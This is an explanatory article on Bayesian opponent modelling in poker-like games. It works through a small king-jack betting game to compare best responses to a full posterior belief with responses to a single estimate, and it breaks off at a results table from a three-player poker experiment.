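# Acting on a full belief about an opponent instead of a single best guess

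## The problem: responding to an opponent you do not know

Opponent modelling is the study of how to predict another agent's actions from its past behaviour, and how to act on the prediction. Researchers have worked on it in poker, robot soccer, automated negotiation and other settings where one agent's result depends on the choices of others. The "opponent" is often a rival, but can be any agent whose behaviour affects the player's payoff, including a partner in a shared task.

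A player facing an unknown opponent can make a single best guess about how the opponent plays and choose the best reply to it. She can also consider several possibilities, give each a probability, and choose the reply that does best on average over all of them. Or she can ignore the opponent's habits and play a strategy that is safe against anyone. Considering several possibilities takes more work than making a single guess, and it helps only when it leads to a different reply.

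Poker is a good place to study the problem because so much is hidden. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) lists the shuffled deck, the opponent's private cards, his unknown way of playing, and folded hands that end without showing what he held. A match against a human may last only two or three hundred hands, so a model of the opponent has to become useful on very little data. Texas hold'em, the best-known form of poker, has on the order of 10^18 states even with two players and fixed bet sizes, so exact answers that a reader can check by hand require a much smaller game.

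### The king-jack game

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) uses a betting game with three cards. The pot holds $2, one dollar from each side. The opponent receives a king or a jack with equal probability, and the player always receives a queen. The opponent looks at his card and bets either $10 or $1. The player sees the bet but not the card, then either calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot).

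If she folds, she loses the dollar she put in. If she calls, the higher card wins the pot, so she wins or loses $11 after a big bet and $2 after a small one. A big bet with a jack is a bluff, since it wins only if she folds.

Ganzfried and Sun also assume that the player never sees the opponent's card, even after a call. She does not learn her winnings until the match is over, because they would reveal the card. They concede that this is unrealistic, since a call in real poker reveals both hands. But the assumption isolates the difficulty of learning about someone from public actions alone, and the worked examples use it unless otherwise noted. The same structure fits an advertising auction, where the private information is how much a bidder values the slot and the public action is his bid.

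### Strategies and best responses

An information set is a decision point as seen by whoever is acting, who doesn't know the hidden cards. The player has two information sets, facing a big bet and facing a small bet. The opponent also has two, holding a king and holding a jack. A strategy sets the probability of each action at every information set, so two numbers fully describe each side's strategy.

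A simplifying assumption reduces that to one number each. Suppose the opponent always bets big with a king. A small bet then reveals a jack, and the player should always call it, winning $2 where folding would lose $1. What remains open is the probability q that he bets big with a jack, and the probability c that she calls a big bet. Her average payoff comes from three cases:

- With a king he bets big. She loses 11 if she calls and 1 if she folds, which averages -11c - (1 - c) = -1 - 10c.
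- With a jack he bets big with probability q. She wins 11 if she calls and loses 1 if she folds, which averages 11c - (1 - c) = 12c - 1.
- With a jack he bets small with probability 1 - q. She calls and wins 2.

Each card comes up half the time, so her payoff per hand is

v = [(-1 - 10c) + q(12c - 1) + 2(1 - q)]/2 = (1 - 10c + q(12c - 3))/2.

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent strategy. Here we can find it by comparing the two extremes. Calling every big bet (c = 1) earns (9q - 9)/2, and folding to every big bet (c = 0) earns (1 - 3q)/2. Calling therefore earns 6q - 5 more than folding, so it is better only if q exceeds 5/6, that is, if the opponent bluffs with a jack more than five times in six.

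The threshold is high because the opponent bets big with every king, so even if he bluffs with half his jacks, he has a king for two-thirds of his big bets. Folding always loses 1, while calling wins or loses 11, so calling is better once the chance of a jack exceeds 5/11. After a big bet, the chance that he has a jack is q/(1 + q), which equals 5/11 when q = 5/6.

For any fixed q, the payoff is linear in c, so the best response to a known q is to call everything or fold everything, except at q = 5/6, where all values of c earn the same.

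### Playing safe, and what it costs

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who knows nothing about q can still protect herself by playing a Nash equilibrium strategy. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. Every equilibrium of such a game gives her the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees her at least that expected payoff against any opponent.

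In the king-jack game, the player finds her equilibrium strategy by choosing c so that q drops out of the formula. This requires 12c - 3 = 0, so c = 1/4 and v = -0.75, whatever the opponent does with his jacks. If he breaks the assumption that he always bets big with a king, he only helps her, because she loses 2 when he bets small with a king and an average of 3.5 when he bets big. His equilibrium strategy is to bet big with every king and with five jacks in six, which makes her indifferent between calling and folding. The value is negative because he knows his card and she does not, so an average of -0.5 per hand would be a good result for her.

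Her payoffs per hand against three opponents, all of whom always bet big with a king, look like this:

| Reply to big bets | Always bluffs (q = 1) | Equilibrium (q = 5/6) | Never bluffs (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call all (c = 1) | 0 | -0.75 | -4.5 |
| Call a quarter (c = 1/4) | -0.75 | -0.75 | -0.75 |
| Fold to all (c = 0) | -1 | -0.75 | 0.5 |

Exploitation is how much a strategy earns against a particular opponent beyond the value of the game. Calling everything exploits the constant bluffer for 0.75 per hand, and folding to every big bet exploits the honest opponent for 1.25. Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, relative to the value, against the opponent that punishes it most. Calling everything has an exploitability of 3.75, which it loses against the honest opponent. Folding to every big bet has an exploitability of 0.75, though no opponent in the table inflicts that much.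 The worst opponent for it bets small with his kings and big with his jacks. She calls the small bets and folds to the big ones, averaging -1.5 against him. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

The middle row of the table shows the weakness of playing safe. The player earns the same from an opponent who bluffs with every jack as from one who never bluffs, though both are making costly mistakes. Southey and colleagues call equilibrium solutions pessimistic because they are designed for an optimal opponent, while people and programs have weaknesses. Ganzfried and Sun point out that it would be odd to keep playing paper only a third of the time against someone who has played rock in each of the first thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors. They add that an equilibrium strategy also loses its guarantee in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum.

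Knowing the opponent can greatly increase a player's winnings in full-size poker. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. Their approximate equilibrium player beat a weak program called A60 by 93. A response built specifically for A60 beat it by 2,170, but the responses built for six other programs all lost to A60. The researchers typically used five million recorded hands to build a response, and nobody has that many when first facing a stranger. The experiment does not show how much of the gain a player can collect while still learning who the opponent is.

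### Types, and where the idea came from

A player who does not yet know how her opponent plays can write down the possibilities. A type is one complete hypothesis about how the opponent plays, and the type space is the set of all types her belief can give probability to. The prior is her probability distribution over types before she has seen any play, and the posterior is that distribution updated on the play she has observed. The Bayesian best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff under the whole posterior.

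The notion of a type goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. In the 1960s game theory dealt almost entirely with games whose rules and payoffs every player knew. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, traced the lack of progress on other games to an infinite regress. If two firms do not know each other's costs, the first firm's choice depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced such a game with one that begins with a lottery assigning each player a type. Each player learns only their own type, but everyone knows the odds. This removes the regress and leaves an ordinary game with a hidden chance move, like the deal of a card. Karl-Göran Mäler, in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which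 Harsanyi shared with John Nash and Reinhard Selten, said that game theorists had until then regarded the difficulty as insurmountable.

In Harsanyi's framework, a player's type specifies their payoffs, resources and beliefs, and each type's behaviour must still be derived by analysing the game. In opponent modelling, a type usually specifies the behaviour directly. This is simpler, and it lets the type space include opponents who play badly for no reason. Both approaches use the rule Harsanyi called the Bayesian hypothesis, which is to assign a subjective probability to everything unknown and then maximise expected payoff.

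### Updating a belief over two types

The smallest useful type space for the king-jack game contains two types. The bluffing type bets big with every jack (q = 1), and the honest type never bets big with a jack (q = 0). Both bet big with every king. Suppose the player assigns the bluffing type a prior probability of 0.6, perhaps because she has met more bluffers than honest players at this table.

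Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of each type proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that this type would have produced the observed play. With two types the rule is easiest to use in odds, the probability of one type divided by the probability of the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the observation under the bluffing type / chance under the honest type).

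The prior odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The bluffing type bets big on every hand, and the honest type bets big only with a king, on half of them. A big bet is therefore twice as likely from the bluffing type, and each one doubles the odds:

| Big bets seen, no small bets | Odds of the bluffing type | Probability of the bluffing type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.92 |

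A small bet drops the odds to zero, because the bluffing type never makes one and the ratio is therefore zero. No later run of big bets can raise the odds again, since zero doubled is still zero. Until a small bet appears, each big bet makes the bluffing type more likely but never certain, because an honest opponent still opens with three big bets in a row one time in eight.

Each big bet is weak evidence because the opponent's card stays hidden. If the card were shown after every hand, a big bet with a jack would prove that he was the bluffing type, and a big bet with a king would leave the odds unchanged. Because the player cannot tell these cases apart, the effect of a big bet falls between them, doubling the odds that the opponent is the bluffing type.

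The calculation also assumes that the opponent plays one strategy for the whole match. Southey and colleagues make the same assumption but call it unrealistic, since real opponents gradually change how they play, learn, and sometimes set traps.

### Three ways to reduce the belief to one strategy

A point estimate is a single opponent strategy that the player treats as certain. The oldest kind is based on observed frequencies and needs no prior. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each agent models the others by the average frequencies of their past actions. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) treats it as the archetype of this approach. Ganzfried (2025) notes in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that these frequencies approach an opponent's true strategy if that strategy stays fixed and every action and its circumstances are visible.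 When cards stay hidden, the player does not know which situation to count an action under.

The king-jack game avoids that trouble only because of the assumption about kings. The fraction f of bets that are big should be close to (1 + q)/2, so the estimate of q is 2f - 1. Fifteen big bets in twenty hands give an estimate of 0.5. Without the assumption, the same fifteen bets would also fit an opponent who bets big three-quarters of the time, whatever card he holds.

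The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single type with the highest posterior probability. Even this is hard to compute in large games, so Southey and colleagues approximate it by sampling strategies from the prior and taking the most probable one in the sample.

The posterior mean is the average of all the types' strategies, weighted by each type's posterior probability. Ganzfried warns that the player must average complete plans of play, because averaging the action probabilities separately at each information set can change the expected payoffs. The king-jack opponent acts only once per hand, so the player can average q directly. With the two types above, the mean of q equals the probability of the bluffing type.

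After a single big bet, the observed frequency and the MAP estimate of q are both 1, while the posterior mean is 0.75. Calling becomes profitable when q reaches 5/6, so the first two estimates favor calling and the posterior mean does not.

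## When the full posterior changes the decision

A player who responds to the MAP estimate or the posterior mean ignores the rest of the posterior. This makes no difference if the player uses the mean, because the full posterior would lead to the same choice. This is true in every game, which limits what a full posterior can add.

### The payoff against a belief equals the payoff against its mean

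Take the two-type belief again, with probability 0.6 on the bluffing type, and suppose the player calls a fraction c of big bets. She earns c - 1 per hand against the bluffing type and 0.5 - 5c against the honest type. Her expected payoff is

0.6(c - 1) + 0.4(0.5 - 5c) = -0.4 - 1.4c.

Suppose instead that she faces a single opponent who bluffs with exactly 60% of his jacks. Putting q = 0.6 into the payoff formula gives (1 - 10c + 0.6(12c - 3))/2, which is also -0.4 - 1.4c. Her payoff is the same in both situations for every c, so her best response is the same too.

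Ganzfried and Sun prove this in general. Call a complete plan s, meaning one fixed action at every information set. Type t plays plan s with probability t(s), the posterior gives type t the probability p(t), and u(σ, s) is the player's payoff when she plays σ against plan s. Then

payoff against the belief = Σ_t p(t) Σ_s t(s) u(σ, s)
= Σ_s [Σ_t p(t) t(s)] u(σ, s)
= payoff against the posterior mean.

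The first line averages over the types and over the plans each type may play. The second line only reorders the sums, and its bracket is the probability of plan s under the posterior mean. With infinitely many types, integrals replace the sums over types. The proof also holds for more than two players and for games that aren't zero-sum. With several opponents, the player has to average their joint plans, because her beliefs about one opponent may depend on her beliefs about another. Ganzfried and Sun suspect that others already knew the result, but they had not seen anyone state it.

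The mean is enough for choosing a reply, but the player still needs the distribution to update her belief. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) give an example with a coin in *From Predictions to Decisions*. One forecaster believes that each toss lands tails with probability 1/3, independently of the others. Another assigns probability 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but for n tails in a row the first gives 1/3^n and the second gives 1/3. Similarly, a player who is certain that q = 0.6 and a player who holds the two-type belief both fold in the first hand. After two big bets, the first player still believes that q = 0.6 and folds, while the second has a mean of 0.86 and calls.

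### Uncertainty alone does not make the player hedge

The theorem implies that a player who is unsure about her opponent should respond to the mean of her belief as if it were a known strategy. In the king-jack game, the best response to a known strategy is to call everything or fold everything, so uncertainty doesn't generally lead her to choose something in between. With a mean of 0.83 she folds to every big bet, and with a mean of 0.84 she calls every one.

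After two big bets, the mean is 6/7, so calling earns the player 6 × 6/7 - 5 = 1/7 of a dollar more per hand than folding. There is still a 1/7 chance that the opponent is honest, in which case calling costs her $5 more per hand than folding. She calls everything anyway, and her strategy has the same exploitability, 3.75, as that of a player who is certain she faces a bluffer.

Ganzfried and Sun's example is just as extreme. They drew opponents from a broad prior under which an opponent bets big half the time on average, whichever card he holds. Before any play, the Bayesian best response is to call every bet of either size. It earns an average of 0 per hand against these opponents, while the equilibrium strategy earns -0.375. Even though the prior is broad, an opponent could punish this best response heavily.

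The theorem covers a player who responds to the true mean, averages complete plans, cares only about the current hand, wants the highest average winnings, and faces an opponent whose play does not depend on hers. If any of these conditions fails, the shape of the posterior can change her decision.

### When the single guess is not the mean

With a prior of 0.6 on the bluffing type, a player who uses the MAP estimate calls from the first hand. Compared with folding, calling gains her $1 per hand if the opponent is a bluffer and loses her $5 if he is honest, so she loses an average of $1.40 per hand (0.6 × 1 - 0.4 × 5 = -1.4). The Bayesian player folds until she has seen two big bets in earlier hands, then calls the next one. The bet in front of her does not count toward the two, because the 5/6 threshold already allows for how kings and jacks produce big bets.

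The MAP player switches to calling as soon as the bluffing type is more likely than not. A wrong call costs five times as much as a right call gains, so she should call only when that type's probability exceeds 5/6. Her mistake costs $1.40 in the first hand. In the second hand it costs $0.50 if the first bet was big, which happens with probability 0.8, and nothing if it was small, because then she and the player using the full posterior both know the opponent is honest and fold. From the third hand on, the two play identically. Using the full posterior is therefore worth $1.80 per match on average.

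Responding to the MAP estimate can work less well when there are more types and more replies. Southey and colleagues warn that if the posterior has several peaks, the best response to any one of them may be a poor choice. Suppose one reply wins 3 against type A and loses 3 against type B, another does the reverse, and a third wins 1 against both. If the probabilities of A and B are 0.55 and 0.45, the reply to type A averages 0.3 and the third reply averages 1. A player who responds to a single type never picks the third reply, since it is not the best response to either. A Bayesian player picks it because it has the highest average payoff, not out of caution.

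A measured loss from a MAP response can come from how the response was approximated rather than from relying on a single best guess. In Ganzfried and Sun's simulation, an approximate MAP response lost 0.165 per hand before observing any play, while the exact Bayesian response earned 0 against the same opponents. The prior's peak coincides with its mean, so an exact MAP player would have started by calling everything, just as the exact Bayesian player did. The loss must come from the approximation, which chose one strategy from a sample of 1,000.

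Once the posterior has narrowed around one strategy, the choice of estimate hardly matters. Ganzfried and Sun show that a small error in estimating the opponent's strategy produces only a small error in the payoff. In the king-jack game, a player whose estimate of q is off by 0.02 loses at most 0.12 per hand, and only if the error puts her on the wrong side of 5/6.

### When a type links several decisions

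The king-jack opponent acts once per hand, but in most games an opponent acts several times, and his type affects all of those actions. Suppose he has two opportunities to raise. One type always raises, the other never does, and the player gives each type a probability of one half. The probability that he raises twice is one half, because the first type always does so. If she averages the types separately at each decision, she gets a strategy that raises with probability one half each time, which gives a probability of only one quarter that he raises twice.

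This error can cost her money. Say that after his first raise she can fold and lose $1, or stay in. If she stays, she loses $3 when he raises again and wins $2 when he does not. By the action-by-action average, staying loses $0.50, which is better than folding, so she stays. But only the first type raises at all, so he will certainly raise again and she will lose $3.

To average correctly, she takes each sequence of his actions, computes the probability that each type plays all the actions in it, and averages over the types. Here the average is 0.5 for "raise" and also 0.5 for "raise, then raise again". To get the probability of a single action, she divides the average for the longer sequence by the average for the shorter one, as *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) sets out. The second raise follows the first with probability 0.5/0.5 = 1. The division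 is undefined when the shorter sequence has probability zero, but then no type in her belief reaches that point.

The result is an ordinary strategy of raising half the time and, after a raise, always raising again. A theorem by Harold Kuhn guarantees that such a strategy exists if the player never forgets what he has seen and done. As Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state it in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, any random choice among complete plans can then be replaced by a strategy that randomises separately at each information set and reaches every outcome with the same probability. The theorem fails for players who forget, and for a team whose members cannot communicate during play, which in this respect is like one forgetful player.

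It is easy to average the wrong probabilities when computing the expected posterior strategy. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) defines this strategy in a footnote as the average probability of each action at each information set. The paper later justifies responding to it because payoff is linear in the probabilities of sequences, which are the correct probabilities to average. Averaging action probabilities gives the same result as averaging sequence probabilities if the opponent acts at most once per hand. The results also agree if the posterior treats his information sets as independent, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages.

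Independence holds in the setting of Johanson and Bowling's main theorem. They give each information set its own prior, unrelated to the others, and assume that every observed hand reveals both players' cards. Each observed action therefore changes the belief about only one information set, and the footnote's claim holds exactly.

A fold breaks the independence because the opponent's cards stay hidden. Southey and colleagues' formula then adds up, over every hand he could have held, the chance that he would have taken all of his observed actions. If he raised twice, the player learns that he raises twice with some of those hands but not which ones, so her beliefs about all of them become linked. Priors built on general traits, such as aggression, link information sets from the start. Southey and colleagues argue that full-size Texas hold'em needs such priors because a player will almost never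 see the same information set twice. Averaging one action at a time is therefore likely to be wrong in the largest games.

The same problem occurs outside games. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films to a user who is equally likely to be either of two types. One film is almost certain to please the first type and displease the second, and another is almost certain to do the reverse. Two more films have an average chance of 0.62 of pleasing the user. If the service ranks films individually, it recommends the second pair, and the user has a more than 10% chance of disliking both. The first pair almost always includes a film the user enjoys.

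### When the reply affects what the player learns

The theorem compares replies by what they earn in one hand. Johanson and Bowling state this limit when they derive the rule for a case in which "only one more hand is to be played". This limit doesn't matter in the king-jack game, because the player sees the opponent's bet before she acts and never sees his card. Her reply cannot affect what she learns later, so she can treat each hand separately.

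In real poker, a call can reveal the opponent's cards, and a fold usually does not. A call that loses money on average may therefore be worth making if the player can use what she learns in later hands. How much she can learn depends on the spread of her belief. If she is certain that q = 0.6, she has nothing to learn about the opponent and no reason to accept the loss for information. If she holds the two-type belief, which has the same mean, she does have a reason, because she would know his type after seeing a single jack behind a big bet.

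### When average winnings are not the goal

Two beliefs can also give the same average result but different spreads of possible results. Suppose the player calls every big bet for a hundred hands. Against an opponent who is known to bluff with 60% of his jacks, she should expect to lose about $180, with some variation from the luck of the cards. Under the two-type belief, her expected loss is also $180, but she has a 0.6 chance of roughly breaking even and a 0.4 chance of losing about $450. This difference matters if she cannot afford to lose $450, but not if she wants only the highest average.

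Risk aversion can make mixing the best choice. Suppose the posterior puts 0.9 on the bluffing type, and the match is long enough for the luck of the cards to even out. A player who cares only about her average winnings calls every big bet and expects to lose $0.45 per hand. Now suppose that each dollar lost beyond $1 per hand hurts her three times as much as other dollars. Calling every big bet carries a 10% chance of losing $4.50 per hand, and counting the last $3.50 three times lowers its value to her from -0.45 to -1.15. Folding to every big bet is worth -0.85. Her best choice is to call 30% of big bets, which is worth -0.73 and loses at most $1 per hand on average against either type.

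If she knew instead that q was exactly 0.9, her average result would certainly be -0.45, so the extra penalty would not apply and she would call everything. The mean is the same in both cases, but the difference in spread changes her best reply. A fixed cap on losses has a similar effect, as does preparing for the worst of several beliefs.

### When the opponent reacts

The proof uses the same probabilities of the types for every reply, which is correct only if the opponent plays the same way whatever the player does. Ganzfried and Sun describe an opponent who starts out very conservatively and becomes aggressive once he suspects that someone is exploiting him. He need not have planned this, because a run of weak cards can make anyone look conservative, and he may notice that impression and take advantage of it.

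How much the player loses when her opponent changes strategy depends on how she has been replying to him. Suppose she folds to every big bet because he is honest, and he eventually notices and starts bluffing with every jack. She earns 0.5 per hand before the change and -1 after it, compared with -0.75 throughout for the equilibrium strategy. Even if she never adjusts, folding beats equilibrium as long as he stays honest for more than a sixth of the match. Calling everything against a bluffer is much riskier. It earns 0 while he bluffs and -4.5 once he stops, so he would have to keep bluffing for more than five-sixths of the match for calling to beat equilibrium. A posterior over fixed strategies contains no information about how soon he will change.

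The early poker work provides little experimental evidence on this point. In a small poker game, Southey and colleagues ran their Bayesian players against a program that learned during the match, and the Bayesian best response did substantially worse than the MAP response. They suggest that the posterior did not settle quickly, so the best response was computed against several quite different strategies at once. They decline to draw firm conclusions because a learning opponent violates the assumptions of every method they tested.

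### Why a best response promises more than it delivers

A player can choose the right reply and still overestimate what it will earn, because she usually computes the gain from the same estimate she used to choose the reply. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value will on average get less than she estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to rank highest if its estimate is too high.

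Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With thirty such options, the highest estimate averages about 2. Real differences between the options reduce this disappointment, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected its figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart.

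Poker has far more than thirty possible strategies. Johanson and Bowling modelled a slightly over-aggressive program called Orange from a million observed games, then computed a series of responses that relied increasingly on the model. The responses that relied on it most won more against the model but markedly less against Orange itself. This was partly because the model assumed Orange would call wherever there were no observations. But the responses still overfitted after the researchers removed that assumption, so errors in the observed frequencies also contributed.

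Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to calculate the effect exactly. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent has thrown rock, rock and paper. The raw frequencies are 2/3 rock, 1/3 paper and no scissors. Against those frequencies, paper wins two-thirds of the time and never loses, so its expected score is 0.67 per round.

A Bayesian player might start from a Dirichlet(2,2,2) prior, a standard distribution over strategies whose mean is what she would estimate if she had already seen each throw twice. Adding the three real throws gives counts of 4, 3 and 2, so her posterior mean is 4/9 rock, 3/9 paper and 2/9 scissors. Paper now has an expected payoff of 4/9 - 2/9 ≈ 0.22.

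Both players choose paper, and their agreement doesn't depend on which throws they saw. The prior gives rock, paper and scissors equal weight, and every reply earns 0 on average against an even mixture. After n real throws, the prior therefore multiplies every reply's expected payoff by n/(n + 6), which leaves their order unchanged. The factor is 1/3 after three throws and 0.91 after sixty.

No reply can gain anything on average against an opponent who throws at random. Yet the estimated gain from the best reply to the raw frequencies, averaged over all possible sets of three throws, is 0.44 per round. The Bayesian estimate is 0.15, which is also too high for that opponent but is correct on average over opponents drawn from the prior. Choosing the reply with the highest estimate does not bias the Bayesian player's estimate, because she has already taken the observed throws into account in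 valuing each reply. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment for this reason, and call it "disciplined skepticism". It removes the disappointment only to the extent that the prior is right.

The lower figure changes her decision when departing from the even mixture also brings a loss. She might have to pay for the analysis, or expect to lose something when the opponent notices that she always plays paper. The player who uses raw frequencies will accept a loss of up to 0.67 per round, but the Bayesian player keeps to the even mixture once the loss exceeds 0.22.

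## Choosing the types and the prior

The two-type belief in the king-jack game leaves out every opponent who bluffs with only some of his jacks. Suppose he bluffs with nine jacks in ten. The player should call his big bets, since calling beats folding whenever he bluffs with more than 5/6 of his jacks. But he bets small in one hand out of twenty on average, and after the first small bet she correctly applies Bayes' rule and gives the bluffing type probability zero. From then on she is certain that he is honest and folds to every big bet, earning -0.85 per hand when calling would earn -0.45.

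A larger type space covers more opponents, but the player then needs more hands to tell them apart and more computing time to find a reply. The main options for the type space differ in how much she can infer about the rest of the opponent's play from one observed action.

### A short list of complete policies

The simplest type space is a list of complete policies, each giving the opponent's action probabilities in every situation. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) uses such a list to let an agent work with partners it has never met. Its method, Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination (HBA), combines Harsanyi's types with Richard Bellman's equation for planning over many steps. After each action, HBA updates the probabilities of the types, uses them to weight possible continuations, and takes the action with the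 highest expected long-term payoff. A type can be any program that turns the history of play into action probabilities, so the list can include partners who learn or react.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in a foraging game on a grid. Each player and each item of food has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if the players' levels add up to at least the item's level. HBA's list held four hand-written rules, such as "go to the closest food". None of them was exactly right in the hardest test, because the two partners either had limited sight or learned during play. HBA still cleared the grid in 83% of games, compared with 73% to 75% for three learning algorithms that had no list. In the games they completed, it also earned more than twice as much per step as those algorithms.

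The researchers also tested HBA at a public science exhibition, where 241 visitors played twenty rounds of rock-paper-scissors against either HBA or a learning algorithm. With a small set of simple behaviours and a uniform prior, HBA won significantly more often than both the visitors and the other algorithm.

With a short list of policies, the player learns quickly because a few actions can single out one policy, which the player can then use to predict what the opponent will do in situations the player has never seen. Updating takes little computation, since the player only computes how likely each policy was to produce the observed action. Planning takes a lot, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with the number of steps HBA looks ahead.

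*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) mentions three sources for the policies: experts, records of past play, and programs that generate policies from the rules of the game. One generator in the paper evolves two populations of decision trees, one for each player, and tests them against each other. It scores each tree on its payoff and on how much it differs from the rest of its own population. Without the score for difference, the trees tended to become very similar or identical.

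The same problem is likely in any population of trained agents. If training rewards only success, a hundred agents may include only a few types. Such training also tends to eliminate bad players, the opponents a player most wants to recognise and exploit.

### Counts at every information set

The player can avoid writing policies by putting a separate distribution over action probabilities at each information set. Ganzfried and Sun call the Dirichlet distribution the most natural choice. Suppose the opponent folds, calls and raises with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃. A Dirichlet(α₁, α₂, α₃) distribution gives these values a density proportional to

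x₁^(α₁ - 1) × x₂^(α₂ - 1) × x₃^(α₃ - 1).

The α's are counts, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Each fold the player sees at that information set adds 1 to α₁, and the mean probability of folding is α₁/(α₁ + α₂ + α₃). The larger the total, the more evidence it takes to move the mean. Southey and colleagues put a Dirichlet(2,2,2) distribution at every information set of Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two rounds of betting. This prior is broad and rules out no region of strategies.

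The weakness of the independent prior is that an observation in one information set doesn't change the player's belief about any other. Suppose an opponent raises once in each of ten different situations. The player's estimate of his chance of raising goes from 2/6 to 3/7 in each of those situations and stays at 2/6 in an eleventh. If she assumed instead that he raises equally often everywhere, she could pool the ten observations, and her estimate would be 12/16 in every situation. In Texas hold'em, information sets almost never recur, so under the independent prior her belief stays close to where it began.

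Hidden cards also mean that exact updating takes a lot of computation. Southey and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 strategies from the Dirichlet prior before each match and updated only their probabilities. Against an equilibrium player, a single strategy had most of the probability in fewer than twenty hands. This happened quickly because the sample was small, and the strategy was only the best fit among those 1,000.

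### A few parameters for a whole strategy

The player can link the information sets by assuming that a few traits determine everything the opponent does. The king-jack examples already do this, since q fixes his whole strategy once he always bets big with a king. For Texas hold'em, Southey and colleagues asked a poker expert for a model with five parameters:

- the share of the other player's possible hands that his hand must beat before he opens the betting;
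- the share it must beat before he raises an existing bet;
- how often he bluffs, as a fraction of the game-theoretically optimal frequency;
- how often he folds, also as a fraction of the optimal frequency;
- how often he sets a trap by playing a strong hand quietly.

A second set of five numbers describes how the opponent believes the player plays. The ten numbers generate a complete strategy. The prior gives each number an independent normal distribution with a mean and variance that the expert chose. A single exposed bluff can now raise the predicted rate of bluffing throughout the game.

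The model can represent only the play that its ten parameters can describe. No setting of them exactly matches an opponent who bluffs often on the last card and never before it, so the best fit will be wrong both on the last card and before it. Southey and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the most favourable case, with opponents drawn from the expert prior itself. Even then, over two hundred hands, their Bayesian player did only about as well as a program that relied on observed frequencies. They suggest that two hundred hands may be too few to narrow the belief in such a large game.

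### Starting from a reference strategy

A Dirichlet prior with equal counts starts from an opponent who picks his actions at random. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, start from a competent one. At each point in the betting, their program behaves as if it had already watched the opponent make five decisions there according to an approximate equilibrium. If the equilibrium takes an action with probability p, and the opponent has taken it c times in n real decisions, the estimate is

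(5p + c)/(5 + n).

Suppose the equilibrium raises half the time and the opponent has raised in three of ten decisions. The estimate is (3 + 2.5)/(10 + 5), or 37%. After thirty raises in a hundred decisions, it is 31%, and the prior has little effect. Where the program has not observed any decisions, the estimate remains 50%.

These frequencies do not show which cards the opponent raises with, so the program searches for a strategy that fits them and is close to the equilibrium. If he raises 30% of the time instead of 50%, it assumes he raises with his best 30% of hands. The result is a point estimate, even though the method uses a Dirichlet prior.

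Ganzfried and Sandholm matched the program with three weak entrants from past computer poker competitions. It won between 27% and 91% more than their approximate equilibrium player, even though it played that same equilibrium for the first 1,000 of every 3,000 hands. But against a program that always raises, its win rate fell for several hundred hands after it began exploiting its opponent. In hand 1,006 it held a very weak hand on the last card and kept raising. It had rarely seen this opponent respond to a series of raises at that point, so it relied on the prior, under which the opponent would fold weak hands as an equilibrium player does. The opponent raised back, and the program lost a large pot. A prior centred on equilibrium is most misleading in the parts of the game that equilibrium play seldom reaches.

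A player can also draw a boundary around the reference strategy, treating every strategy inside it as equally likely and ruling out the rest. Ganzfried and Sun give an algorithm for this uniform prior as well as one for the Dirichlet. The danger is that the player can't learn that an opponent's strategy lies outside the boundary. In the king-jack game, suppose most opponents bluff with about half their jacks, so she spreads her belief evenly over values of q from 0.3 to 0.7. Her posterior mean can never exceed 0.7, so she folds to every big bet, even after a hundred in a row. Against an opponent who always bluffs, this costs her $1 per hand for the whole match. With a Dirichlet prior of the same mean, her posterior mean would eventually pass 5/6 and she would start calling.

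### A test of the centre in three-player poker

In *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) compared an equilibrium-centred prior with a broad one. They used three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a four-card deck, and the rules allow a single one-chip bet per hand. Their program kept a separate model of each opponent in each of the three seats, and built each model from ten strategies drawn from the prior. It played an equilibrium strategy for a hundred hands, then a best response to the average of the drawn strategies, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

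The other players were ten programs that students had written for a class project and three exact equilibrium strategies. Every group of three played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards each time. The table gives average winnings in thousandths of a chip per hand, with standard errors of about 0.5 in the first column:

| Player | Equilibrium-centred prior | Broad prior |
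|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 48 | -54 |
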